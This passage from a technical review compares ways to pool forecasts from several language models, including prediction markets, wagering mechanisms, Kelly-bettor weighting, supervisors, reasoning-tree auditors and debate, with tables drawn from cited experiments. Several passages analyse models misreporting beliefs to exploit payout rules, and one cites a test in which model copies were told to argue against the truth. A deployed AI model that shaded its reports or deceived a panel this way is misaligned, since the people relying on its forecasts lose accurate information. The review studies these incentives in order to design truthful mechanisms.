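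Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Every buyer had a private maximum price and every seller a private minimum, spaced evenly from $0.75 to $3.25. In equilibrium, six units trade at $2.00, though no trader is told this. There were ten markets per model, each with five rounds of up to 300 turns. Spread in the table is the typical distance of trades from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The last column is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

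| Traders | Spread, round 1 | Spread, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Mean price, round 5 | Gains achieved, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | $2.24 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | $1.82 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | $2.13 | 91% |
| People (Smith) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | $2.03 | Not given |

None of the AI markets settled as closely as the human one. The human figures seem to come from a single session, because the trade counts are whole numbers, but the gap is wide in every round.

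The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4's traders improved on the best offer by a cent at a time and rarely traded until the two sides' prices were almost equal, so rounds ended before they had made all the profitable trades. Gemini's traders would accept a gap of about 50 cents, but their prices never settled. GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest of the three models, came closest to the human pattern, helped by buyers who often raised their bids by more than 25 cents. Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size, and they warn against reading much into that result. More turns per round might also have helped GPT-5.4.

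This is a better argument against running an exchange for language models than against using an LMSR, where nobody has to bargain. It also provides little evidence about forecasting, because the traders had only private values and no facts to pool.

### Is the price better than an average?

If a fixed rule sets how many contracts each model buys, an LMSR is just another pooling formula. For example, if each of the five reviewers buys contracts equal to *b*/5 times the log-odds of its forecast, with the pessimist buying "unsafe", the price comes to 0.73, which is exactly the logarithmic pool of their forecasts.

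Jha, Leplat and Phan (2025), in *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training*, use the formula in this way to choose training data. Their "traders" are measurements of each example, such as how rare it is, and a weighted sum of these measurements sets the holdings. On mathematics problems, the method did about as well as the best single measurements. It involves no stakes, and no one learns from its prices. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) traces a longer line of work on artificial markets, in which simulated traders have a budget and a simple betting function, and notes that theorists have connected such markets mathematically to machine-learning algorithms.

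An LMSR can add something only if its traders respond to prices or gain and lose influence over time. Begin and colleagues allowed both, but compared their market only with a single copy of the model and with debate, in which the copies read one another's answers and then answer again. When one of the ten copies was told to work against the truth, debate got 74.0% right and the market 67.6%. With nine such copies, the market got 59.6% right and debate 44.0%. They did not test a vote or average of the same ten copies, which would probably have scored close to a single copy because the copies mostly made the same mistakes.

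Galanis did not test an average either, but the puzzles are simple enough to calculate one. If each trader correctly worked out the probability from its own clues, the average of the three answers would put 0.75 on the truth in the easy puzzle, 0.83 in the medium one, 0.25 in the hard one and 0.50 in the very hard one. The median January market did better on the first three, with prices near 1 on the easy and medium puzzles and 0.73 on the hard one, and matched the average on the very hard one.

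The January markets look worse by Brier score, because a minority ended up confidently wrong. Across the four puzzles, the average of private forecasts would score 0.226, while the January markets scored 0.266 and the April markets 0.149. So trading beat averaging only with the stronger models, and on puzzles whose clues were designed to fit together perfectly.

Forecasting real events is messier, and models usually share most of their evidence. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a human market beat the language models. The paper leaves open whether the models would come closer to the market's accuracy if they could see and respond to one another's estimates. An LMSR would let them do this, but no published study appears to have compared its closing price with a plain average of the same models' forecasts.

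## Can each model's stake decide how much its answer counts?

Traders in an LMSR have to work out what earlier trades reveal, and language models are unreliable at this. A wagering mechanism removes that step by having every model submit a probability and a wager at the same time, without seeing the others' answers. After settlement, a scoring rule determines how much each model gains or loses. The company can also weight each probability by its wager when averaging them, so a model that stakes more has more influence on the answer and more to lose if it is wrong.

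### Splitting the pot by accuracy

Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed the standard design, weighted-score wagering. Let *w*ᵢ be model *i*'s wager, *W* the total of all wagers, and *s*ᵢ the model's score, here 1 minus its Brier penalty, so that higher is better. The model's net payout is

*w*ᵢ × (*s*ᵢ − Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ/*W*).

A model gains money if its score beats the wager-weighted average and loses money if it falls short. The payouts sum to zero, so the mechanism needs no sponsor. If the five models that reviewed the software change each wager $10, they receive:

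| Forecast that the change is safe | Payout if safe | Payout if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +$1.24 | −$2.76 |
| 0.8 (two models, each) | +$0.94 | −$1.06 |
| 0.7 | +$0.44 | +$0.44 |
| 0.3 | −$3.56 | +$4.44 |

No model can lose more than it wagered. Splitting a wager among several copies of a model changes nothing, so a supplier that enters ten copies gets no extra influence unless it also stakes more, whereas in an ordinary vote it would get ten votes. *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* (2014) proves that this is essentially the only mechanism of its kind that treats all players alike, rewards accuracy, gives no advantage to fake identities, and depends only on each player's share of the pot.

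The trouble is that the wagers reveal very little. Let *W*₋ᵢ be the total that the other models wagered and *b*₋ᵢ their wager-weighted average score. The payout can then be rewritten as

*w*ᵢ × (*W*₋ᵢ/*W*) × (*s*ᵢ − *b*₋ᵢ).

A model that expects to beat the others can always raise its expected payout by wagering more, even though *W* grows too, while one that expects to do worse should wager nothing. A rational model therefore bets either nothing or the maximum, and one that expects to win narrowly stakes as much as one that is sure of winning easily.

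The fraction *W*₋ᵢ/*W* causes a second, smaller problem. Suppose a model believes the change is safe with probability 0.7 and wagers $10. It expects the others to wager $40 in total if the change is safe but only $20 if it is unsafe. The fraction is then 0.80 if the change is safe and 0.67 if it is unsafe, so accuracy pays better when the change is safe, and the model does best by reporting 0.74 instead of 0.7. Lambert and colleagues show that this bias disappears as each player's share of the money shrinks, but it may still matter on a panel of five.

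### Betting in proportion to an expected advantage

Luo and colleagues fix both problems with a family of mechanisms that they call WALLA. They drop the fraction and add a charge that grows with the square of the wager:

payout = *w*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *b*₋ᵢ − *cw*ᵢ).

Here *c* is a positive number that the company chooses, and the baseline *b*₋ᵢ depends only on what the other models report and wager. A model's own forecast affects its payout only through *s*ᵢ. Because the scoring rule is proper, the model maximises its expected payout by reporting its actual belief, whatever the others do and whatever positive amount it has wagered. Economists call this a dominant strategy. This holds even if seeing the others' answers would change the model's belief, since it should then report the new one.

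To find the best wager, let *A* be the advantage the model expects, meaning its expected score minus the expected baseline. Its expected payout is *wA* − *cw*². The slope of this curve, *A* − 2*cw*, is zero at

*w* = *A*/(2*c*),

which earns an expected *A*²/(4*c*). If *A* is zero or negative, the best wager is nothing.

With *c* = 0.5, the best wager equals the expected advantage. Suppose three models, before seeing one another's answers, expect advantages of 0.20, 0.05 and −0.10:

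| Forecast | Expected advantage | Wager | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, compared with a plain mean of 0.60. A company with a threshold of 0.75 would ship the change under the weighted average but not under the plain mean.

An expected advantage is only the model's own estimate. A model that honestly reports a probability *p* calculates its expected score as 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.91 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.6. An overconfident model therefore overestimates its score and bets too much. It loses money as a result, but the company gives its answers too much weight until it learns to bet less.

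### Two baselines, each with a flaw

Luo and colleagues offer two versions of the baseline. WALLA I uses the weighted average of the other models' scores, while WALLA II pools the other models' forecasts and then scores the result.

WALLA I can pay a model that has no information about the question. In the software panel, the model that reported 0.7 made $0.44 under weighted-score wagering whether or not the change was safe, because the Brier penalty of an average forecast is always smaller than the average penalty of the individual forecasts. The same thing happens under WALLA I. The other four models' mean is also 0.70, and with equal wagers, any model that reports 0.70 beats their average score by 0.055 whatever the outcome. A model that could predict the others' reports could collect this riskless profit, known as arbitrage, without reading the code. Under WALLA II, its score would exactly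 equal the baseline and it would earn nothing.

WALLA II loses normality, the property that a rival's improvement never helps you. Suppose a model estimates a probability of 0.5, while two rivals report 1 and 0, and the second has wagered twice as much as the first. The rivals' pooled forecast is 1/3. If the first rival changes its forecast to 0.5, the pooled forecast drops to 1/6, because the rivals' errors no longer partly cancel. The original model's expected payout rises because it now faces a weaker baseline. It could therefore profit from sharing its estimate with one rival, which the company may not want to encourage.

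Unlike weighted-score wagering, both versions can also cost the company money. With scores between 0 and 1, the most it can lose on a question is 1/(4*c*), or 0.5 when *c* = 0.5, however many models take part and however much they wager. Doubling *c* halves this limit and what a model can expect to earn by doing research. It also halves every wager, which leaves the weights unchanged. The company faces a similar trade-off when it sets *b* in an LMSR.

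### Do the wagers find the right models?

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on four fairly small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are general-purpose models, and Aloe and BioMistral specialise in medicine. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to choose its wagers. The network reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the question. Once the question is settled, the model's own payout is enough to calculate the best wager, which the network learns to predict. This means no model needs access to another's internal state.

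The table gives accuracy on four of the five datasets, using WALLA I. MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The networks tested on ARC-Challenge had learned to wager on MMLU. PubMedQA asks yes-or-no questions about medical research, and one randomly chosen model received the relevant abstract. In the last row, a second model received an irrelevant abstract. "Calibrated" means the researchers had first adjusted every model's confidence to match its record. The central combiner is a network that reads all four models' internal states.

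| Dataset | Best single model | Equal weights | Wagers | Wagers, calibrated models | Central combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 79.8% | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| MMLU | 87.2% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.4% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| PubMedQA, one abstract | Not given | 76.5% | 82.1% | 86.2% | 84.8% |
| PubMedQA, plus an irrelevant abstract | Not given | 74.6% | 81.2% | 87.2% | 84.4% |

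Weighting answers by wager beat weighting them equally every time, by 1.6 to 6.6 points, and came within about three points of the central combiner, which had far more information. Weighting models by their own confidence was less reliable. It scored 74.4% on MedMCQA, below equal weighting, because some of the weaker models were overconfident.

Without calibration, the wagers beat the best single model only on MedMCQA. Much of the gain over equal weights probably comes from ignoring weak models, since BioMistral got 47% of the MedMCQA questions right and Gemma 2 got 63%. When Luo and colleagues repeated the test with only Llama 3.1 and Aloe, which are about equally good, wagers improved on equal weights by no more than 0.3 points on any of the three exam datasets. On MedMCQA, a plain average of those two models got 81.8% right, slightly more than the four-model panel with uncalibrated wagers,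 so a company could have matched the mechanism there by dropping the other two models. Luo and colleagues did not test the obvious middle course of giving each model a fixed weight based on its past accuracy.

Wagers are more clearly useful when the best-informed model changes from one question to the next. In another test, every participant was a copy of Aloe, and only one copy, chosen at random for each question, saw the relevant abstract. A copy answered 87.6% of questions correctly with the abstract and 63.1% without it. When all copies counted equally, the combined answer was right 71.7% of the time with four copies and 67.2% with eight. When wagers set the weights, it was right about 87% of the time in both cases, because copies without the abstract learned to bet almost nothing.

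The fifth dataset, BayesX, is harder for methods that give more weight to confident forecasts. Its questions start with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and the evidence tends to move the correct probability towards 0.5, so the copy that sees the evidence gives a less confident forecast than the others. The table shows how far the combined forecast was from the correct probability, in percentage points (total variation distance).

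| Weights | 4 copies | 12 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| Each copy's confidence | 44.0 | 44.6 |
| Wagers | 8.7 | 24.0 |
| Central combiner | 6.5 | 7.9 |

The informed copy always made the largest wager, but weighting answers by wager worked much worse with twelve copies than with four, probably because the small wagers of eleven uninformed copies add up.

Small bets by models that should not bet at all may also explain why all four uncalibrated models lost money on average on MMLU, although the margins of error for two of them included zero. A model could always avoid losses by betting nothing. Part of the problem may be the training target, which is the best wager in hindsight and so can never be negative. Suppose a model beats the baseline by 0.2 on half of a group of similar questions and trails by 0.2 on the other half. Its average advantage is zero, so with *c* = 0.5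 it should bet nothing. But its best wagers in hindsight are 0.2 and 0, and a network that learns to predict their average will bet 0.1. It then loses 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 per question on average, about the size of the losses on MMLU. Independent suppliers would have little reason to keep taking part if they expected to lose money.

### Weights from past winnings

A company that can't see its models' internal states can learn which ones to trust by letting them bet repeatedly with their winnings. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse traders who follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of their money. When a contract costs *P* and a trader believes it will pay out with probability *p*, with *p* above *P*, the trader stakes a fraction (*p* − *P*)/(1 − *P*) of their wealth. If every trader follows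 the rule and treats the price as fixed, purchases match sales when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose three models each start with a third of the money and forecast probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that the change is safe. The market price is 0.60. The first model stakes 75% of its money on "safe", the second bets nothing, and the third stakes half of its money on "unsafe". If the change is safe, their shares become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Each new share equals the old share multiplied by *p*ᵢ/*P*, the model's probability for the outcome divided by the market's.

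This update is exactly Bayes' rule. If the company started by giving each model a one-in-three chance of being the right one to follow, the new shares are the probabilities it should assign after seeing the result. Averaging forecasts with these probabilities as weights is called Bayesian model averaging. Luo and colleagues reach the same result by starting with weighted-score wagering, replacing the proper score with *p*ᵢ/*P*, and having each model wager everything it has won so far. The update also has the form of multiplicative weights, a standard learning method that multiplies each forecaster's weight by a number based on its latest performance.

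Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that such a market's total logarithmic penalty exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's starting share of the money. For five models with equal starting shares, the limit is ln 5, or about 1.6, however many questions they answer. The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. In Kohli's tests, a majority vote of nine judges often did worse than the best judge, but nobody could be sure in advance which judge to follow. If the judges reinvested their winnings in a market, the best one would gradually gain more weight.

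The guarantee compares the market with one model at a time, but a panel can do better than any of its members. Suppose one model puts a probability of 0.9 on the correct answer to odd-numbered questions and 0.1 on the correct answer to even-numbered ones, and a second model does the reverse. An equal-weight average always puts 0.5 on the correct answer, for a penalty of 0.69 per question. Under the wealth rule, the first model holds 90% of the money after the first question, so the market puts only 0.18 on the correct answer to the second. The money then returns to an even split and the pattern repeats, for an average penalty of 1.20 per question. Luo and colleagues state a similar bound against every fixed mixture of the models, but this example violates it after two questions. A wager that depends on the question, as in WALLA, could avoid the problem by giving each model weight only on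 the questions it answers well.

Reinvestment also creates a new reason to misreport. The Kelly rule assumes that a model bets to make its money grow steadily. A model that instead maximized its expected balance would report certainty whenever its own estimate differed from the price. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) show in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that proper scores do not fully remove the incentive to misreport under a common version of multiplicative weights. This version multiplies each weight by 1 − *ηℓ*, where *ℓ* is the forecaster's Brier penalty and *η* is a learning rate, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

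In one example, a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.5 while everyone else reports 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so a small gain in accuracy is worth more in that case. With three forecasters and *η* = 0.5, this forecaster does best by reporting about 0.53 instead of 0.5.

That exaggeration is small and easily removed. Freeman and colleagues treat each forecaster's weight as money and have it wager a fraction *η* through the weighted-score payout. The new weight is the old one times 1 − *η*(*ℓ*ᵢ − *ℓ̄*), where *ℓ*ᵢ is the forecaster's penalty and *ℓ̄* is the weighted average penalty. The new weights sum to one without rescaling, and honesty is the best way to gain weight on the next question. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) adds a converse result that, within a broad class of learning rules, only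 those whose update works like a self-financing wagering mechanism are truthful.

The new rule encourages honest reports but has a weaker theoretical guarantee. Its extra penalty compared with the best forecaster could grow with the square root of the number of questions, whereas the limit on this penalty for Kelly bettors does not grow. Freeman and colleagues found almost no difference between the truthful rule and ordinary multiplicative weights on people's forecasts for two seasons of American football, with 267 games in each. A third method, tuned for Brier penalties but not truthful, did better than both. A forecaster that planned several questions ahead could still gain by misreporting under the truthful rule, though only very slightly in the cases the researchers examined.

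### What a bet reveals

Todasco's pilot is the most direct evidence on whether a company can skip the training and simply ask its models to bet. Three models predicted whether six others would correctly answer maths and logic questions, 5,400 times with wagers and 5,400 times without. In the betting condition, each model started with 1,000,000 fictional coins and could stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds.

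| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The size of a stake was clearly related to how likely the prediction was to be right, though timing explains part of the pattern. A model had to spread its coins over 150 predictions in each of four rounds, so in the first round it could stake at most 6,667 coins per prediction on average. By the last round, the average balance was 4.3 million, enough for about 28,700 per prediction, and accuracy had risen from 75.3% to 87.2%. Large bets were therefore more likely to come in later rounds, when predictions were more accurate. But timing alone cannot explain why the largest bets were almost never wrong, because about one prediction in eight was wrong even in the last round.

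The evidence that betting made the predictions more accurate is much weaker. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without it, a difference that could be chance. Accuracy improved faster with betting, by 12.0 points between the first and last rounds compared with 2.9 without it (p = .011), but the betting models started about four points behind.

Much of what they learned was probably which of the six models were weak. Four of the six got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the strong four and failure for the weak two would have been right 86.2% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in either condition. By the end, the betting models expected failure from the weak pair more often than the others did.

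Even a larger accuracy gain would not have shown that the stake caused it. Todasco told the betting models that they were expert gamblers and should maximise their balance, and told the others that they were careful forecasters. The betting models also received a running total of their winnings. Any of these differences could have improved accuracy. The pilot also does not show that a bet measures confidence better than a stated probability, because the models that did not bet answered only yes or no.

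In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models search the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches, give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and choose how much of a virtual $100 to bet at a bookmaker's odds. The first column of figures gives the correlation between a model's stake and its confidence. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2.

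| Model | Stake and confidence | Total staked | Return on bets | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.85 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 0.471 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 0.483 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 0.473 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.20 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 0.471 |

Claude bet more when it was less confident. This can be reasonable at a bookmaker's odds, because a 30% chance can be a better bet than a 70% chance if the payout is high enough. Claude often backed draws and underdogs that it thought were underpriced, and it lost money on them. But at Todasco's even odds, the most likely prediction was always the best bet. How to interpret a stake therefore depends on what the bet pays, and a company that wants to use stakes as weights has to choose the payouts accordingly.

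Weighting by stake would also have to correct for models that tend to bet more, regardless of their accuracy. Gemini staked $84 on a typical match. If Ding and colleagues had weighted the four models by the total amount each staked, Gemini would have had 48% of the influence and Claude 8%, even though Gemini's Brier score was the worst of the four by a small margin.

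## Does an AI supervisor improve on the average of the answers it reads?

A model's wager reflects its confidence in its forecast but doesn't let the company check the reasoning behind that forecast. A supervisor can read that reasoning and act on it. The supervisors in published experiments have nothing at stake, so any improvement over an average must come from their discretion, new information, or extra computation.

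### What the supervisor has to get right

Four of the five models that reviewed the software change put the chance that it was safe at 80% on average, and the fifth put it at 30%. Suppose the fifth model reported a bug. If the bug is real, the change has only a 5% chance of being safe. If the model misread the code, the chance is 80%, the average of the other four forecasts. The panel's mean of 70% is then exactly right if there is about a 13% chance that the bug is real.

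Even so, the company can do better than acting on the mean of 0.70, which leads it to hold the change back and gain nothing. A supervisor that resolves the question by running the code will report either 0.05 or 0.80. It reports 0.80 in 87% of cases, and the company then ships the change for an expected gain of 0.2 units. The check is therefore worth about 0.17 units per change.

A supervisor that only reads the five answers has to guess whether the bug is real. Shipping a change with a real bug costs the company 2.8 units on average. If the supervisor is equally good at recognising real bugs and false alarms, it must be right at least 68% of the time for the company to do better than it would with the mean. A supervisor that dismissed every such report would be right 87% of the time and still cost the company 0.2 units per change.

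### Ten forecasts and three supervisors

*AIA Forecaster*, published in November 2025, tested three kinds of supervisor on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. For each question, ten agents each searched the news separately and gave a probability. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3, which is now several generations old.

| How the ten forecasts became one | New searches | Brier score |
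|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | 0.1140 |
| Median | No | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that searches to resolve disagreements | Yes | 0.1125 |
| Supervisor that reads the forecasts and writes its own | No | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that picks the best forecast | No | 0.1191 |

When the supervisors had no new information, using their own judgment made the forecasts worse. The researchers read the supervisors' reasoning and found that the supervisors gave too much weight to outliers. Trying to pick the best forecast worked hardly better than taking one at random, which scored 0.1199.

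The searching supervisor also outputs its confidence that its new forecast is an improvement. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean. On 3.8% of questions, the result was more accurate than each of the ten forecasts. An average can't do that on a single question, because it always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

The searching supervisor's lead over the mean is only 0.0015, and the researchers report no significance test for it. The two scores also come from different tables. A single randomly chosen forecast scored 0.1182 in the table with the mean and 0.1199 in the table with the supervisors. That difference may only reflect which forecasts were drawn. But if the second set of forecasts was worse by 0.0017 throughout, the mean would have scored about 0.1157 on it, and the searching supervisor's lead would be about twice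 as large. The supervisor that only read the forecasts would still trail the mean, but by only 0.0011.

New evidence probably explains much of the searching supervisor's lead. On the same benchmark, letting the original agents search improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, a gain six times as large as that lead. A fairer test of discretion would give the supervisor's search results to all ten agents and average their revised forecasts. Searching for news about past events can also reveal the outcome. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked later information and found that this barely affected their scores, but they ran that check without the supervisor.

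A simple correction helped far more than any supervisor. The researchers found that models hedge towards 0.5, so they multiplied the log-odds of the final forecast by √3, which would move the software panel's mean from 0.70 to 0.81. This correction lowered the plain mean's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The complete system, with the searching supervisor and the same correction, also scored 0.1076, so on these figures the supervisor added nothing once the forecasts had been corrected.

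The mean of many runs is hard to beat. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging different models can help less. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean of four models' last forecasts scored 0.219, while the best single model scored 0.217.

### Auditing the point where answers diverge

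A supervisor that only reads the answers may do better when it is directed to specific points in them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a supervisor that compares answers at the step where they first diverge. A program splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing. This produces a tree with a shared trunk where the models agree and forks where they disagree.

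At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It picks the branch with the sounder arithmetic, logic and assumptions, then moves on to the next fork. The auditor can see how many models took each branch, but it is told to judge the quality of the reasoning instead of its popularity. If the remaining branches still give different answers and the auditor cannot choose between them, the system uses the majority answer.

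Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on questions with known answers. Each training example paired a branch leading to the right answer with one leading to a wrong answer. They included cases where most models had taken the wrong branch, so the auditor could not succeed just by following the majority.

The experiments used small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, usually three to a panel. Averaged over four ways of organising the panel and four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, majority voting got 56.3% right, a single judge that read the complete answers got 55.8%, and the auditor got 59.5%. The gain was smaller for stronger models. On school mathematics problems, the auditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points for the weakest model but only 0.4 to 0.7 for the strongest, which already got at least 92% right by voting.

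A further experiment shows where the gains come from by giving every method the same three answers to each question. MuSiQue questions require several steps of reasoning over supplied documents, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, compare each method with the majority vote on 3,000 TriviaQA questions.

| Method | MuSiQue accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA mistakes corrected | TriviaQA right answers lost |
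|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% | – | – |
| Single judge | 30.5% | 58.5% | 152 | 192 |
| Auditor, untrained | 32.3% | 60.9% | 105 | 73 |
| Auditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% | 137 | 32 |

The single judge corrected more of the majority's mistakes than the trained auditor did, but it also overturned six times as many right answers. A supervisor should therefore override the majority only selectively. The searching supervisor in *AIA Forecaster* keeps the mean unless it is highly confident.

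The trained auditor had an advantage over the vote because it was trained on questions with known answers. A vote weighted by each model's accuracy on those questions would have been a stricter comparison. But the untrained auditor also beat the vote, by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA, so the tree seems to help even without training.

A supervisor that can only choose among the panel's answers could not have corrected most of the vote's mistakes. On 76% of the TriviaQA questions that the vote got wrong, and 83% of the MuSiQue ones, none of the three models had given the right answer.

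### Independent votes against deliberation

In deliberation, every model on the panel has some of the supervisor's discretion, because each reads the others' answers and may revise its own. A vote or a median then combines the revised answers.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, May 2026) compared deliberation with independent voting. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, had to settle 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi by working out what had already happened. All three received the same search results for each question.

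| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of independent answers | 82.9% |
| Independent answers weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Majority after deliberation | 76.1% |

Weighting by confidence settled only 12 more questions correctly than the best single model. Deliberation did much worse than either, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

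The revisions don't support that explanation. Only 88 of the 3,567 individual answers changed after the models read one another's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The deliberating models were already less accurate before any discussion, averaging about 76% in the first round, compared with 82% for the same models in the independent condition. When all three agreed from the start, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% in the independent condition.

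The first-round prompt was different, and told the deliberating models to rely only on the evidence provided. That may have made them more likely to answer "no" when the search results were incomplete. The experiment is weak evidence that deliberation does harm. It more strongly suggests that discussion did very little, perhaps because the second prompt told models to change an answer only if they found a specific error.

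Deliberation did slightly better in a forecasting experiment. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasoning once, and forecast again. The table gives the average logarithmic penalty of each group's median forecast.

| Group | Information | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | .017 |
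| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | .18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | .14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | .72 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4% after deliberating, while copies of one model did not improve and may have got slightly worse. Only one of the four tests gave a statistically significant result, and it would not remain significant under a strict correction for multiple tests, which the experiment did not apply. The experiment also did not test whether deliberation pools facts spread across the models, because the extra information didn't improve their forecasts even before they deliberated. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites other work in which models that each received different evidence avoided herding and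 made more substantial revisions.

### When computation is equal

None of these comparisons held total computation equal. The searching supervisor ran extra searches and another round of reasoning after the ten forecasts were complete. Yang and colleagues gave every method the same answers, but their auditor then processed about 970 more tokens (pieces of text) per question and the single judge about 1,760, while counting votes used no additional tokens. In both deliberation experiments, every model answered twice. Collecting more independent answers and counting or averaging them might therefore have produced some of the gains.

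*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate between models with majority voting. Three copies of a small model debated for three rounds and beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense. But debate had no advantage over taking the majority of nine independent answers from the same model. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models kept rereading one another's answers.

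*Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting accounts for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate. For one 7-billion-parameter model, voting alone raised average accuracy from 72% to 77%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared the two methods under the same compute limit. Debate did only slightly better than voting, and its wins and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out.

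A proof by Choi and colleagues, described in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It shows that, under certain conditions, debate leaves each model's expected belief unchanged, so discussion moves models away from the truth as much as towards it, much as Kota observed. Those conditions don't always hold. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but nine independent votes did at least as well on the same budget.

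Debate can still beat a majority vote on some tasks. *MADIAVE* (2025) used ten calls to GPT-4o per item to infer product attributes that a listing does not state. Debate got 87.9% right, a majority vote of ten independent answers got 86.7%, and a single answer got 85.7%.

The closest test of a supervisor's role in forecasting held information constant but let the amount of computation vary. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, organised copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in five ways on 100 questions from the exchange Polymarket, with web search turned off. In one arrangement, a lead model divided up each question and combined the results, and this used about 3.2 times as many tokens as averaging three independent forecasts. No two arrangements differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 100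 questions, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, but a supervisor would cost a company about three times as much as averaging.

### Shared errors and persuasive arguments

In Kota's independent condition, 114 of the majority's 203 mistakes were unanimous, so a supervisor would have had no disagreement to investigate in those cases. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models answered "no". Another search might have corrected this mistake, but discussion could not have.

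A supervisor may also choose an answer because it is well argued. *AIA Forecaster* found that supervisors were too easily swayed by outliers, while the single judge in Yang and colleagues' main experiments often deferred too much to the majority. On school mathematics problems where only a minority was right, it chose the right answer just 6.7% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the auditor. Because the bias can go either way, a company can't correct for it without testing its own supervisor.

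Even the trained auditor was sensitive to the order of the branches, which doesn't affect a vote or an average. When Yang and colleagues changed only that order, the auditor changed its decision on 11.9% of MuSiQue questions and 6.1% of TriviaQA questions, though overall accuracy moved by less than one point.

A company can save much of the cost by using a supervisor only where the panel is likely to be wrong. Kota found that split votes were right 57.8% of the time. Confidence helped identify the unanimous mistakes, 102 of which came from questions where the models' average confidence was below the median of 0.91. The panel was right on 97.9% of the remaining unanimous questions, which made up 47% of the total. A supervisor could skip those and search only on the rest. But Kota set the cutoff using the same questions it was tested on, so a company would need to choose its own from past cases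 and check that it works on new ones.

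## Can market making help a person judge a more capable model?

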